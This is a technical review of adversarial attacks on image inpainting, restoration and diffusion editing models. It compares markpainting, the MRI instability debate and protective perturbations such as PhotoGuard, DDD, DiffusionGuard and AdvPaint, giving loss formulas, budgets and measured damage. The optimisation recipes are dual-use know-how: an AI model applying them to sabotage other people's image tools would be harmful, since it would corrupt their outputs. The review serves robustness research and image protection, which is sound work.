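Diffusion models sample at random too, so the theorem does not imply that they must be unstable. It doesn't guarantee that they are stable either, because realism is a requirement on how a model handles ordinary photographs. A model could meet it perfectly and still produce nonsense for photographs that an attacker has altered.

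Randomness also does not remove the ambiguity. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion-based restorers that add convincing details that the input does not support. At each step, the diffusion model proposes content, and the restorer then corrects it to agree with the known pixels. Jin and colleagues argue that the unsupported details can enter with the proposal. They made the proposal less sensitive to small shifts in the half-finished image and tested the change on 1,000 portraits with about a quarter of each picture missing. The fills came closer to the originals, and human judges preferred them in 91.9% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The shifts were inside the sampling process rather than in the photograph, so this was not an attack, but the result suggests that diffusion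 inpainters can have local instabilities that affect what they paint.

### Different faces from the same photograph

If a deterministic restorer is realistic and consistent, its outputs for slightly different inputs should resemble random picks from the possible originals. Ohayon and colleagues demonstrated this with GFPGAN by searching near each low-resolution portrait for inputs that produced very different outputs. The resulting faces differed in hair and apparent gender.

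Chu and colleagues used a similar attack on LaMa to get varied fills rather than ruined ones. The attack, which resembles PGD, starts from a tiny amount of random noise and takes 10 steps away from the default fill, with step sizes between 0.01 and 0.05 that shrink by 5% after each step. It clips the total change to any value at ±0.09. On a scale of 0 to 1, that is about 23/255, nearly twice the 0.05 that Khachaturov and colleagues describe as usually invisible, so some of the changes may be noticeable.

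Random noise left LaMa's fill nearly unchanged, while the optimised noise produced different but plausible faces. Two measures of variety rose from zero for unperturbed LaMa to 0.0606 (LPIPS) and 13.6 (L1, the absolute difference between pixel values). FID rose only from 50.37 to 52.98, so the faces as a group looked almost as realistic as before. Generating a fill took about 2 seconds instead of 0.19.

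Starting the attack from different noise led to different faces. The perturbations clearly differed even when the noise had a standard deviation of only one ten-millionth. Chu and colleagues also used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to steer the fill towards a description such as an angry face.

The faces stayed plausible partly because the researchers adjusted the clipping to keep them so, after finding that the attack could otherwise cause serious artefacts. When they replaced the sign steps with a standard optimiser, the faces became much less realistic as the number of steps grew. An attacker who wants to spoil the fill has no reason to avoid such artefacts.

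Chu and colleagues also report that perturbations produce more varied outputs when the task constrains the output less. They class inpainting of large holes as the least constrained task, followed by style transfer, which repaints a picture in the style of another. The most constrained tasks include removing haze or noise and enlarging a picture slightly. This agrees with the ambiguity explanation and with the tests by Choi and colleagues, in which denoising networks resisted perturbations.

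The published figures don't establish this ranking, though. The style-transfer network varied more than LaMa, with an LPIPS of 0.32 against 0.06, although its task is supposed to be more constrained. The limits on changes were also uneven, at 0.25 for style transfer, 0.09 for inpainting and 0.01 for enlargement. In addition, style transfer repaints the whole picture, while inpainting changes only the hole. A fair test would use the same limit for every task and measure the same area of the picture.

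### The dispute over medical scans

Researchers in medical imaging disagree about whether such instability is specific to neural networks. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* that a scanner can shorten an MRI scan by recording fewer measurements than an image requires, but this makes recovering the image an ill-posed problem. A program then has to supply the missing data, as in inpainting, but the data are frequency components of the image rather than a patch of pixels.

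*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2020) tested six networks for MRI and CT scans and concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable methods. Later that year, *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) ran different tests and found learned methods at least as robust as a classical one in every setting tried.

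| | Antun and colleagues | Genzel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Six existing networks for MRI and CT | More than 25, which the researchers trained themselves |
| Data | Mostly medical scans | Simple signals, handwritten digits, drawn ellipses and knee scans |
| Perturbation | Large effect for a small change, with no fixed limit | Largest error within a fixed limit on the measurement noise |
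| Test of classical methods | Perturbations computed for the networks | Perturbations computed for the classical method itself |
| Results | Mainly pictures | Error curves and pictures |

Antun and colleagues found that almost invisible perturbations caused severe artefacts in the output of several networks. A doctor might mistake some of these artefacts for anatomy. Adding random noise to one of the perturbations did not remove the artefact, so inputs near a harmful one can also be harmful. Classical methods reconstructed the same perturbed scans well.

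They also tested whether the networks could reproduce small visible details, such as playing-card symbols and letters, added to the images. Deep MRI reproduced them faithfully despite its extreme sensitivity to tiny perturbations, while Ell 50 lost them completely. Three of the networks produced worse images when given more measurements than they had received in training.

Genzel and colleagues object that a perturbation designed for a network is a weak test of any other method, so they also attacked their classical benchmark, total-variation minimisation. This method computes an image that fits the measurements and changes as little as possible between neighbouring pixels. Attacking it directly degraded its images too, and optimised noise harmed both kinds of method much more than random noise did. In one case, an attack on a network produced ellipse-shaped artefacts in its output. These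 also appeared when they gave the perturbed measurements to the classical method, so the perturbation had apparently added real features to the data.

Genzel and colleagues added random noise to the measurements during training. When they trained one network without it, that network's error rose sharply at an optimised noise level of about 15%. They suggest that Antun and colleagues' networks were unstable because their training did not account for noise. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP, one of their unstable networks, was trained on data with noise.

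These results are compatible, because Antun and colleagues showed that some well-performing networks are unstable, while Genzel and colleagues showed that learned methods can be stable, without claiming that all are. Later medical reviews lean towards caution with both learned and classical methods. According to *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues found that a classical method was also sensitive, and that networks were more robust. A 2025 review, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, recommends similar care with learned and conventional techniques.

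The reassuring result does not carry over directly to inpainting, because Genzel and colleagues trained their networks to match the original images, mostly by squared error, and used no adversarial loss. In the black-or-white case, that kind of training leads to the stable grey fill. LaMa and EdgeConnect use adversarial losses, which bring them closer to the conditions under which the theorem implies instability.

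## How does the damage grow with the strength of the attack?

The theorem of Ohayon and colleagues gives no figure for any particular network, but Khachaturov and colleagues measured the effect of perturbations on six inpainters in 2021. They used 16 images from Places2, a large collection of scene photographs, with holes covering 5%, 10% or 20% of the picture. They ran 100 steps of markpainting towards each of three plain colours, with budgets from 0 to 0.3.

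### Markpainting at different budgets

The table covers EdgeConnect and two other networks, RFR and RN. RFR fills the hole in several rounds from the edge inwards, while RN adjusts its internal values separately for the known and missing areas. The squared distance is the average squared difference between the attacked fill and the clean fill. Its square root gives the typical change in a pixel of the fill, on a scale from 0 to 1.

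| Network | Squared distance at ε = 0.05 | Typical change | Multiple of budget | Squared distance at ε = 0.3 | Typical change | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFR | 0.019 | 0.14 | 2.8 | about 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.9 |
| EdgeConnect | 0.042 | 0.20 | 4.1 | about 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| RN | 0.062 | 0.25 | 5.0 | about 0.13 | 0.36 | 1.2 |

With a budget of 0.05, the attacker can raise a visible brick pixel from 0.40 to at most 0.45. A typical pixel in EdgeConnect's fill moves by 0.20, or about 52/255, which is more than the typical error of its unperturbed fills, about 0.12 (18.2 decibels). The multiples compare the typical change in the fill with the largest change allowed in the input, so they understate the amplification if any visible pixel changes by less than the limit.

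A larger budget does more damage, but with diminishing returns. When the budget rises sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.3, the change in the fill roughly doubles for RFR and grows by about half for RN. The first 0.05 changes the fills by 0.14 to 0.25, and each further 0.05 adds 0.02 to 0.03 on average.

Part of this fall in the multiple is unavoidable, because pixel values can't leave the range from 0 to 1. If RN's multiple stayed at 5, an attack with a budget of 0.3 would have to move the fill by 1.5, more than the whole range. A mid-grey fill can move by at most 0.5, or 1.7 times that budget. A targeted attack also has no further change to make once the hole reaches the target colour.

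These figures may understate the worst case because Markpainting minimises the fill's distance to a target colour, and any change from the clean fill is a by-product. If the clean fill is dark foliage and the target is a dark colour, even a completely successful attack changes the fill very little. The choice of colour affected the results more than the size of the hole did. The StarGAN results of Ruiz and colleagues showed that the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks can be large.

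### Two pixel scales

The other three networks in the test are CRFILL, GMCNN and the contextual-attention network of Yu and colleagues. Their published distances look much larger. This probably doesn't mean the networks are much weaker, because their squared distance to the target colours is already about four times that of RFR, RN and EdgeConnect with no attack (a budget of zero).

A difference in pixel scale would explain this. Differences between pixels are twice as large on a scale from −1 to 1 as on a scale from 0 to 1, so squared differences are four times as large. Yu and colleagues scaled all inputs and outputs of their network to between −1 and 1. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Image Inpainting via Generative Multi-column Convolutional Neural Networks*, did the same for GMCNN. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *CR-Fill*, do not state a scale for CRFILL. The mixed scales are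 therefore inferred from the scores and the design of two of the networks, and Khachaturov and colleagues do not report them.

If the inference is right, the squared distances for these three networks need to be divided by four to be comparable with those for the other networks. Their amplification is harder to correct, because it also depends on the scale of the budget. If the attack clipped δ on the wider scale, a budget of 0.05 allowed a change of about 6/255, half as much as for the other networks, and the amplification needs no correction. If it clipped δ on the scale from 0 to 1, the amplification needs to be halved.

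### Steps, budget and random noise

The number of steps affects how well the attacker uses the budget. *RefSR-Adv* (Dai and Jiang, 2026) varied both in an attack on super-resolution. The four networks it attacks enlarge a small picture fourfold and copy fine texture from a sharp reference picture of something similar. The attack perturbs only the reference, using PGD to push the output away from the clean output.

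The next table shows how many decibels each network's PSNR, measured against the true large picture, fell on CUFED5, a standard test set. A drop of 6 decibels means the typical error has doubled.

| Network | 2/255, 50 steps | 4/255, 50 steps | 8/255, 50 steps | 16/255, 50 steps | 8/255, 10 steps | 8/255, 100 steps | Random noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSR | 1.04 | 2.38 | 3.56 | 4.55 | 1.77 | 4.07 | 0.01 |
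| MASA | 1.30 | 3.07 | 4.96 | 5.79 | 2.08 | 5.89 | 0.18 |
| DATSR | 3.99 | 7.78 | 10.64 | 11.91 | 5.61 | 12.00 | 0.14 |
| SSMTF | 3.26 | 6.41 | 9.25 | 10.84 | 5.61 | 9.97 | 0.20 |

Here too, the damage grows more slowly as the budget increases. Doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers DATSR's output quality by another 3.79 decibels, while doubling it from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by only 1.27. Decibels are logarithmic, which flattens the curve, but the slowdown remains after converting them to typical errors. DATSR's error rises from 0.041 with a clean reference to 0.100 at 4/255, 0.139 at 8/255 and 0.161 at 16/255.

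For DATSR and MASA, doubling the steps from 50 to 100 did slightly more damage than doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, and it left the reference image closer to the original. DATSR's perturbed reference scored 35.8 decibels against the original with the extra steps and 31.5 with the larger budget. The strength of an attack therefore depends on the number of steps as well as the budget. Khachaturov and colleagues used 100 steps in their budget test but 500 when they computed one picture to fool all six inpainters, so the budget test may not show the most damage markpainting can do.

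Random noise of the same nominal size reduced the quality of the networks' output by at most 0.20 decibels. Without this comparison, a drop in quality under attack might only show that a network handles noisy pictures badly. Chu and colleagues made a similar check on the inpainter LaMa and found that random noise left its fill nearly unchanged. The comparison matters most at large budgets, because at 0.3 random noise would visibly degrade the photograph itself and a poor fill would be less surprising.

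DATSR and SSMTF lost far more than TTSR and MASA. Dai and Jiang attribute this to TTSR and MASA shrinking the reference before using it, which smooths away fine perturbations. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing that step alone. They also attacked versions of the networks trained only to match the original pixels. MASA then lost 2.80 decibels instead of 4.96, which is consistent with the link between realistic textures and instability. The differences for TTSR and DATSR were only 0.12 and 0.50 decibels, and SSMTF lost slightly more than with its usual training.

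None of these figures is an estimate for inpainting. The unperturbed small picture fixed the overall shapes in the output, and the attack mainly replaced the output's textures with artefacts. An inpainter has no small version of the missing content to constrain the shapes it generates.

### The size and shape of the hole

A larger hole leaves the attacker fewer pixels to change but gives the model more to fill in. Growing the hole from 5% to 20% of the picture shrinks the known region only from 95% to 80%, so the attacker loses little. The markpainting test only covers holes up to 20%, so it doesn't measure the effect on edits that keep a face and replace everything else.

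Two holes of equal area can also differ greatly in how far their pixels are from known ones. In a scratch 10 pixels wide, every missing pixel is within about 5 pixels of a known one. At the centre of a square hole 128 pixels wide, the nearest known pixel is about 64 pixels away. Yu and colleagues note that missing pixels near the edge of a hole are much less ambiguous than those near the centre. During training, they multiply the error at each missing pixel by 0.99 to the power of its distance from the nearest known pixel, which gives a weight of 0.95 at 5 pixels and 0.53 at 64. Wang and colleagues also give more weight to errors near the edge.

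If ambiguity makes a fill easier to change, a compact square hole should be more vulnerable than a thin scratch of the same area. This is a prediction, not a measured result. A fair test would vary only the shape of the hole and keep its area, the photograph and the perturbation budget the same.

Hole shape also affects inpainters without an attack. Zeng and colleagues tested CRFILL on 36,500 unperturbed Places2 pictures, each 256 pixels square. It scored 23.4 decibels with square holes 128 pixels wide, 27.8 with irregular holes and 28.8 with holes shaped like objects. Differences in hole area may account for some of this gap.

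Mortazavi and Yan (2020), in *The Impact of Hole Geometry on Relative Robustness of In-Painting Networks*, matched hole sizes more closely. They trained one small network design separately on upright rectangles, rotated rectangles, random geometric shapes and irregular patches derived from video, then tested each version on all four kinds of hole. The version trained on upright rectangles did well on those but worse than the others on the remaining kinds. Randomly rotating the rectangles during training made the network about as robust as training on the video patches did. Mortazavi and Yan suspect that when hole edges align with the network's square filters, the network learns patterns that don't carry over to other shapes. Training on a much larger set of photographs reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

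When a hole has an unfamiliar shape, the model fills it poorly even without an attack. This is another reason to measure the damage against the clean fill rather than the original photograph.

### How the measures mislead

A fill can differ greatly from the original and still look realistic. Wang and colleagues compared GMCNN with an older network, the context encoder, on 200 ImageNet photographs. The context encoder's fills scored closer to the originals, at 23.56 decibels against GMCNN's 22.43, but people judged GMCNN's fill more realistic in 88.3% of the pairs they saw.

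Blurry averages of the plausible fills can also score well on PSNR. Zeng and colleagues report that the network PENNet tends to blur, yet with square holes it scored 23.28 decibels, compared with 22.72 for DeepFillv2. When nine raters chose the best of five fills for each of 45 pictures, they picked PENNet's 6 times and DeepFillv2's 88 times. Only a third of those pictures had square holes, and PENNet scored lower than DeepFillv2 on the other shapes, so the votes contradict PSNR less than they first appear to. But DeepFillv2 also had the better FID even for square holes, at 3.3 compared with 14.7 for PENNet, where lower is better.

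In an attack test, PSNR can overstate or understate the damage. It would count the alternative faces that Chu and colleagues obtained from LaMa as damage, though they were nearly as realistic as LaMa's usual ones. An attack that smears brickwork into an even brown might lower PSNR only slightly and still spoil the repair. *SONIC* (2025), which studies inpainting without attacks, similarly cautions that a lower PSNR does not necessarily mean a worse result, and recommends considering several measures together.

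Other measures also have weaknesses. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) compares ways of filling holes in medical images, such as those left by removing text, and scores only the pixels in the hole. Telea's method, which spreads neighbouring colours inwards, reached an SSIM of 0.96, against 0.83 for two diffusion methods, although its pixel error was slightly higher. Diffusion models can add fine detail that looks good but lowers SSIM in small holes. LPIPS is closer to human judgement but far from perfect. In a study with 20 participants, *ReMOVE* (2024) reports that LPIPS picked the fill people preferred in 71.9% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. The paper's own score, which doesn't need the original picture, picked it in 74.7%.

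*High-Fidelity Image Inpainting with Multimodal Guided GAN Inversion* (2025) argues that comparing a filled picture with the original does not work for large holes. It favours FID and two related measures that test whether a classifier can separate real pictures from filled ones. All three need many pictures, and on a small set of celebrity portraits the two classifier-based measures gave every method a score of zero. FID would also be unsuitable for the markpainting test, because its 16 photographs are far too few to estimate how the 2,048 features it uses vary together.

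The area over which a researcher averages the error can change a score more than the attack does. Suppose the typical error in the hole is 0.2, which is 14 decibels and easy to see, and the program has copied the known region exactly. If the hole covers 5% of the picture, averaging over the whole picture reduces the squared error to a twentieth and raises the score to 27 decibels. If the hole covers 20%, the same damage to each missing pixel gives 21 decibels. Someone comparing these two scores might conclude that larger holes are more vulnerable, even though the damage to each missing pixel is the same.

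The loss of quality also depends on how good the output was before the attack. DATSR lost 10.64 decibels with the references most similar to the small picture and 8.63 with the least similar, and Dai and Jiang conclude that their attack works better when the reference is similar. Most of the difference comes from the clean outputs, which were better with more similar references. The attacked outputs were almost equally bad, at 17.12 decibels with the most similar references and 17.56 with the least similar.

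For diffusion inpainters, whose fills vary from run to run, *Anti-Inpainting* compares the fills for protected and unprotected pictures using the same random seed.

### When can people see the perturbation?

Khachaturov and colleagues describe a budget of 0.05 as usually invisible, but this is their own judgement, not the result of a viewer test. Dai and Jiang treat a perturbation as imperceptible when the perturbed reference scores above 35 decibels against the original. With 50 steps, their references scored about 36 to 37 decibels at 8/255, which passes, and 31 to 32 at 16/255, which fails. Markpainting's budget of 0.05 is a little under 13/255, between those two. On the same trend it would score about 33 decibels and fail too, though markpainting's perturbations may have a different pattern.

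Neither rule establishes whether a person would notice the perturbation. Equally strong noise has the same PSNR in a clear sky, where people spot it easily, as in brickwork, where the texture hides it. Visibility also depends on the size of the picture on the screen and on whether the viewer has the original for comparison. A convincing test would show people photographs with and without the perturbation at normal size and measure how often they can tell them apart.

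How the damage grows with the strength of the attack matters more for inpainting than for the attack on reference images, which Dai and Jiang point out users rarely look at. In the street photograph, the program copies the perturbed wall into the finished picture, so anyone who looks at the repair also sees the perturbation.

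## How are diffusion inpainters disrupted?

Markpainting attacks networks that run once per fill, but a latent diffusion inpainter runs its main network dozens of times. Computing a gradient through all those runs takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Since 2023, researchers have looked for points in the process that take less memory to attack and where a small perturbation still spoils the fill.

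### From the photograph to the fill

When the restorer opens the street photograph in Stable Diffusion's inpainting model, the encoder reduces its 786,432 colour values to 16,384 numbers, four for each cell of a 64 by 64 grid. A network called a U-Net receives this encoded photograph, the mask, the prompt and a second grid that starts as random noise. It predicts the noise in this second grid. The program removes some of that noise and runs the U-Net again, usually for a total of 20 to 50 runs, and then the decoder turns the grid into a picture.

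Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdvPaint* that the U-Net receives the same encoded photograph and mask at every step, and only the noisy grid changes. An error that a perturbation causes in the encoded photograph therefore stays in the U-Net's input throughout the process.

Inside the U-Net, residual blocks combine neighbouring cells, and attention blocks connect cells that are far apart. An attention block computes

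output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

In self-attention, every cell has a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V), which are lists of numbers computed from the cell's current contents. The block compares a cell's query with the keys of all the cells. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the cell's output is the weighted average of all the values. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a manageable range.

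A cell in the scratch might score 2 against a brick cell and 1 against a pavement cell. If there are no other cells, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the cell takes mostly from the brick. A perturbation that changes the scores to 1.3 and 1.7 changes the weights to 0.40 and 0.60, so the cell takes more from the pavement. The attacker can also distort the values, in which case the cell receives the wrong texture even if the weights are correct.

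In cross-attention, the queries come from the grid, while the keys and values come from the prompt. A perturbation in the photograph can therefore alter only the queries, and so change which words each cell responds to.

The attacker has little direct influence on the decoder, which receives only the output of the denoising. Any damage to the fill has to come through the earlier stages.

The compute and memory needed to calculate a gradient depend on where the attacker measures the loss. A loss on the encoder's output needs one pass through the encoder. A loss inside the first denoising step adds one pass through the U-Net. A loss on the finished picture needs every denoising pass, and backpropagation must keep all their intermediate results in memory. *Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression* (Son, Lee and Woo, 2024) calls this infeasible for a normal run of 20 to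 50 steps. *MIRAGE* (2026) notes the further obstacle that users can reach most of the powerful editors only through an interface that hides the weights.

Many programs let the user choose a strength between 0 and 1. At strength 1, the hole starts as pure noise. At 0.8, as Son and colleagues explain, the program adds noise to the hole's original contents until they are 80% of the way to pure noise, then starts denoising from there, skipping the earliest steps. The blanking is then incomplete, because some of the hole's original contents reach the U-Net through the noisy grid.

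### PhotoGuard

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) presents PhotoGuard, which consists of two targeted attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both use a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 200 steps of size 2/255.

The encoder attack ignores the denoising altogether. With E for the encoder and z_grey for the encoded version of a plain grey picture, it solves

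minimise ‖E(x+δ) − z_grey‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A successful perturbation leaves the photograph looking the same to a person, but the U-Net receives an encoding close to that of a grey rectangle. The model can still follow the prompt, however. Salman and colleagues took a photograph of two men watching tennis, left their heads unedited and prompted the model for a wedding. After the encoder attack, the model still painted wedding suits, but with visible artefacts.

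The second attack covers the denoising too. With f for the whole model and t for a grey picture, it solves

minimise ‖f(x+δ) − t‖², within the same budget

The suits disappeared in the tennis photograph. Computing the gradient through the full process required more than the 40 GB of memory on the largest graphics card available, so the researchers backpropagated through only a few denoising steps. Son and colleagues report that the attack used four steps and still took 25 GB of memory and 19 minutes per picture.

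The published pseudocode for these attacks, if followed literally, would push the image far outside the perturbation budget, because each pass subtracts the whole accumulated perturbation from an image that already contains earlier perturbations. Subtracting the accumulated perturbation from the original image gives the intended result.

Salman and colleagues measured the effect by making 60 edits with and without each perturbation, using the same starting noise for both, and comparing the two sets.

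| Perturbation | FID from clean edits | PSNR against clean edits |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.57 | 19.21 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 14.91 |
| Full-process attack | 167.6 | 13.58 |

The random noise had the same intensity as the attacks. Salman and colleagues describe the edits made with it as almost identical to the clean ones, but their score of 19.21 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 0.11, which is not negligible. Almost any change to the input evidently alters a diffusion inpainter's fill somewhat, so the attack's contribution is the difference between its scores and those for random noise.

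The choice of starting noise also makes the attacks look more effective. The researchers first searched for noise that produced a realistic edit of the clean photograph, then reused it for the perturbed one. Because they had picked the clean edits for quality, any different result was likely to look worse.

### Attacking the early steps

Diffusion models tend to determine the layout of an image in the first denoising steps and add detail later. If a perturbation can disrupt the layout, an attacker doesn't need to optimize it over the later steps.

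Son and colleagues built DDD on this idea. Stable Diffusion numbers its noise levels from 1,000 (pure noise) down to 0, and DDD computes its loss at levels close to 720. These levels come early enough to affect the layout, and the model still passes through them when the user sets the strength to 0.8, which skips levels above 800. Son and colleagues also found that the U-Net's internal values are similar at neighbouring levels, so a perturbation computed at one level should also work at nearby ones.

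DDD is untargeted, which raises the problem of what to push away from. A diffusion inpainter has many possible clean fills, and averaging their pixels gives a blur. DDD averages the U-Net's internal values instead, in three stages:

1. It searches for a sequence of text tokens that describes the photograph well, judged by how accurately the U-Net predicts noise when given those tokens.
2. It runs the U-Net on the clean photograph with these tokens and many different samples of noise, records the outputs of the self-attention layers, and averages them. Call the average φ.
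3. It uses PGD to maximise ‖φ − H(x+δ)‖², where H(x+δ) stands for the same layers' outputs on the perturbed photograph.

With a perturbation budget of 12/255 and 250 iterations, each averaging seven gradients, DDD took less than six minutes and used 16 GB of memory. On 381 image-prompt pairs, the FID between attacked and clean fills was 118.97 for DDD and 66.25 for PhotoGuard.

The token search accounts for only part of this. Using an empty prompt to compute φ still gave 111.43, and on Stable Diffusion 2 the empty prompt did better than the searched tokens, at 112.11 against 106.13. The paper's PSNR values, about 29.4 decibels for DDD and 29.6 for PhotoGuard, are hard to interpret because they correspond to a typical error of about 0.03. That does not fit with the LPIPS distances of 0.50 and 0.43, or with the 13 to 15 decibels that other studies report for PhotoGuard.

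DiffusionGuard, from Choi and colleagues, goes to the very first step. They noticed that an ordinary diffusion model predicts only a rough outline at that point, while an inpainting model already reproduces a face from the known region in detail. They attribute this to its training, which rewards copying the known region. DiffusionGuard disrupts that first prediction by making it as large as possible:

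maximise ‖n̂(z_T, x+δ, m)‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here z_T is the initial random grid and n̂ is the noise that the U-Net predicts in it. The researchers leave the prompt empty, because they cannot know what an editor will type. (The published update rule subtracts the gradient, which would shrink the prediction. Maximising it requires adding.)

The arithmetic of denoising helps to explain why the first prediction matters. At any step, the noisy grid is a mixture

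z_t = a_t·z + b_t·n

of a finished grid z and noise n. Given the predicted noise n̂, the model's implied estimate of the finished grid is

ẑ = (z_t − b_t·n̂)/a_t

Near the start, a_t is close to zero, so the division magnifies errors. If a_t is 0.1 and b_t is 0.995, an error of 0.05 in the predicted noise shifts the estimate by about 0.5. Late in the process, with a_t at 0.9 and b_t at 0.44, the same error shifts it by only 0.02. The program moves only part of the way towards the estimate at each step, so later predictions can correct some of the error, although they use the same perturbed photograph.

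Choi and colleagues gave each method 90 seconds on an H100 graphics card and a perturbation budget of 16/255. With the mask used to compute the perturbations, the fills scored 12.60 decibels against those for the clean images with DiffusionGuard and 12.87 with PhotoGuard. The methods differed more clearly in how well the fills matched their prompts, as the CLIP score fell from 30.15 without a perturbation to 27.89 with PhotoGuard and 26.55 with DiffusionGuard.

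On masks that neither method had used, 11 seconds of DiffusionGuard reportedly disrupts inpainting about as much as 90 seconds of PhotoGuard. With the original mask, both scored 14.06 decibels after 11 seconds, and DiffusionGuard needed 45 seconds to match PhotoGuard's final score. Much of DiffusionGuard's advantage therefore comes from varying the mask during the computation, and less from the loss.

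### Attacking attention

AdvPaint measures its loss inside the attention blocks. For cross-attention, Jeon and colleagues maximise the change in the queries, added up over the layers l:

L_cross = Σ_l ‖Q_l(x+δ) − Q_l(x)‖²

They do the same for self-attention, using the queries, keys and values together, and the total loss is the sum of the two parts. They argue that earlier perturbations often damage only the region that carries them. One of their examples uses a photograph protected by AdvDM, an earlier method that maximises the diffusion model's training loss. When an editor asks for an orange, the model generates it perfectly, although the surroundings come out noisy.

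AdvPaint computes one perturbation for the main object and another for its surroundings, because an editor may replace either. Maps of the attention weights suggest that the perturbations work as intended. The model's attention moved to other parts of the picture when it was replacing an object, and stayed on the newly generated object when it was replacing the background. Jeon and colleagues report that FID was more than 100 points higher than with earlier methods. FID depends heavily on the choice and number of pictures, so this figure can't be compared with the FID scores of DDD or PhotoGuard from other tests.

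*Structure Disruption* (He, Tian et al., 2025) uses a narrower loss, which maximises the change in the self-attention queries alone, and only at the first denoising step. The paper argues that self-attention first picks out the contours of the main subject, and that a model that has lost the contours cannot recover. In its attention maps for a protected picture of a dog, the model had almost stopped attending to contours by the eleventh of 50 steps. Cross-attention had failed to connect the word "dog" to the animal even earlier, although the loss did not include cross-attention.

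Their account of the first steps seems to conflict with that of Choi and colleagues, who saw fine detail immediately. Both accounts can be right if the model copies the known region in detail from the start but fills in the hole gradually.

He and colleagues compared six perturbations on Stable Diffusion 2. The table gives the results for 100 portraits in which the face was the known region. PIQE estimates distortion without a reference image, and a higher value means worse quality.

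| Perturbation | PSNR against clean fill | FID from clean fills | CLIP score | PIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 17.12 | 155.45 | 28.79 | 25.80 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 14.90 | 183.85 | 29.01 | 30.27 |
| PhotoGuard, full process | 14.60 | 189.16 | 28.01 | 32.36 |
| DiffusionGuard | 14.88 | 197.89 | 27.74 | 33.47 |
| DDD | 13.41 | 233.19 | 26.01 | 38.92 |
| Structure Disruption | 12.37 | 265.21 | 25.06 | 43.02 |

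Structure Disruption did the most damage on every measure, and it also performed best on 100 pictures of animals and objects. The comparison probably disadvantaged DiffusionGuard, because every method ran for 300 iterations and DiffusionGuard's developers recommend 800. It also left out AdvPaint, the method most similar to Structure Disruption.

The budget is harder to compare with other work because He and colleagues limit the total size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 12, while the other methods limit the change to each value. The paper doesn't state the pixel scale. If values run from 0 to 1, a total of 12 is about 3.5/255 per value when spread evenly over the whole photograph, or about 11/255 when concentrated on a face that fills a tenth of it. This kind of limit also allows a few pixels to change a great deal.

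Protection was much weaker at lower strengths. On the portraits, DiffusionGuard had almost no effect by strength 0.7, while Structure Disruption still worked at 0.6. He et al. attribute the general decline to the growing influence of the original picture. It may also occur because, at lower strengths, the inpainter skips the step for which these two methods compute their losses.

*PromptFlare* (Na, Hong and Woo, 2025) targets cross-attention with a perturbation that acts as a decoy and is meant to work with any prompt. A decoy is possible because attention weights add up to 1, so extra weight on one token must come from the others. Suppose a cell gives the word "brick" a weight of 0.6 and the marker that opens every prompt a weight of 0.2. If a perturbation raises the marker's weight to 0.8, the words together can have at most 0.2, and the prompt loses most of its influence on that cell.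 Choosing a token that all prompts share would also remove the need to guess the editor's words.

### What the attacks cost

Published running times differ because the researchers used different hardware and settings. Son and colleagues report 19 minutes for PhotoGuard and almost six for DDD. He and colleagues ran both for 300 iterations with one gradient per iteration, and measured 2 minutes 52 seconds for PhotoGuard and 2 minutes 33 seconds for DDD. Structure Disruption took 1 minute 29 seconds under the same conditions.

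DiffusionGuard took 1 minute 46 seconds for its recommended 800 iterations, so 300 would take about 40 seconds, less than half the time Structure Disruption took. On these figures, attacking one denoising step instead of 50 is two to four times faster, not 50 times. PhotoGuard had already avoided most of the computation by backpropagating through only a few steps.

### Which part of the model is weakest?

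Each of these methods rests on a claim about where diffusion models are vulnerable. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) tested such claims by attacking one module at a time with the same procedure. The loss was the change in the chosen module's output, measured over all the denoising steps:

maximise ‖f_k(x+δ) − f_k(x)‖, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.1

where f_k is the output of module k. The attack took 15 PGD steps of 0.01 and simulated 15 denoising steps. The final pictures used 100. A budget of 0.1 is about 26/255 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is roughly twice DDD's.

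The main experiment used image variation, in which the model redraws an entire picture to fit a prompt, without a mask. A second experiment used inpainting, with 500 triplets of picture, prompt and mask made from 100 pictures with five prompts each. The masks covered everything except the main object, and the model repainted the covered area. Both experiments attacked Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Module attacked | Variation: PSNR | Variation: CLIP score | Inpainting: PSNR | Inpainting: CLIP score |
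|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 15.58 | 33.82 | 14.33 | 33.04 |
| Residual blocks in the U-Net | 11.82 | 29.89 | 13.53 | 33.44 |
| Layer just before the decoder | 13.39 | 33.17 | 13.29 | 33.69 |
| Random noise | 15.49 | 34.18 | 15.95 | 34.31 |
| No perturbation | – | 34.74 | – | 34.40 |

In image variation, attacking the encoder changed the output no more than random noise did, while attacking the residual blocks changed it far more. In inpainting, however, the encoder attack beat random noise by 1.6 decibels, came within a decibel of the attack on the residual blocks, and lowered the CLIP score more than any other attack. The inpainting results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 followed the same pattern, with 14.24 decibels for the encoder attack, 13.75 for the residual block attack and 15.97 for random noise.

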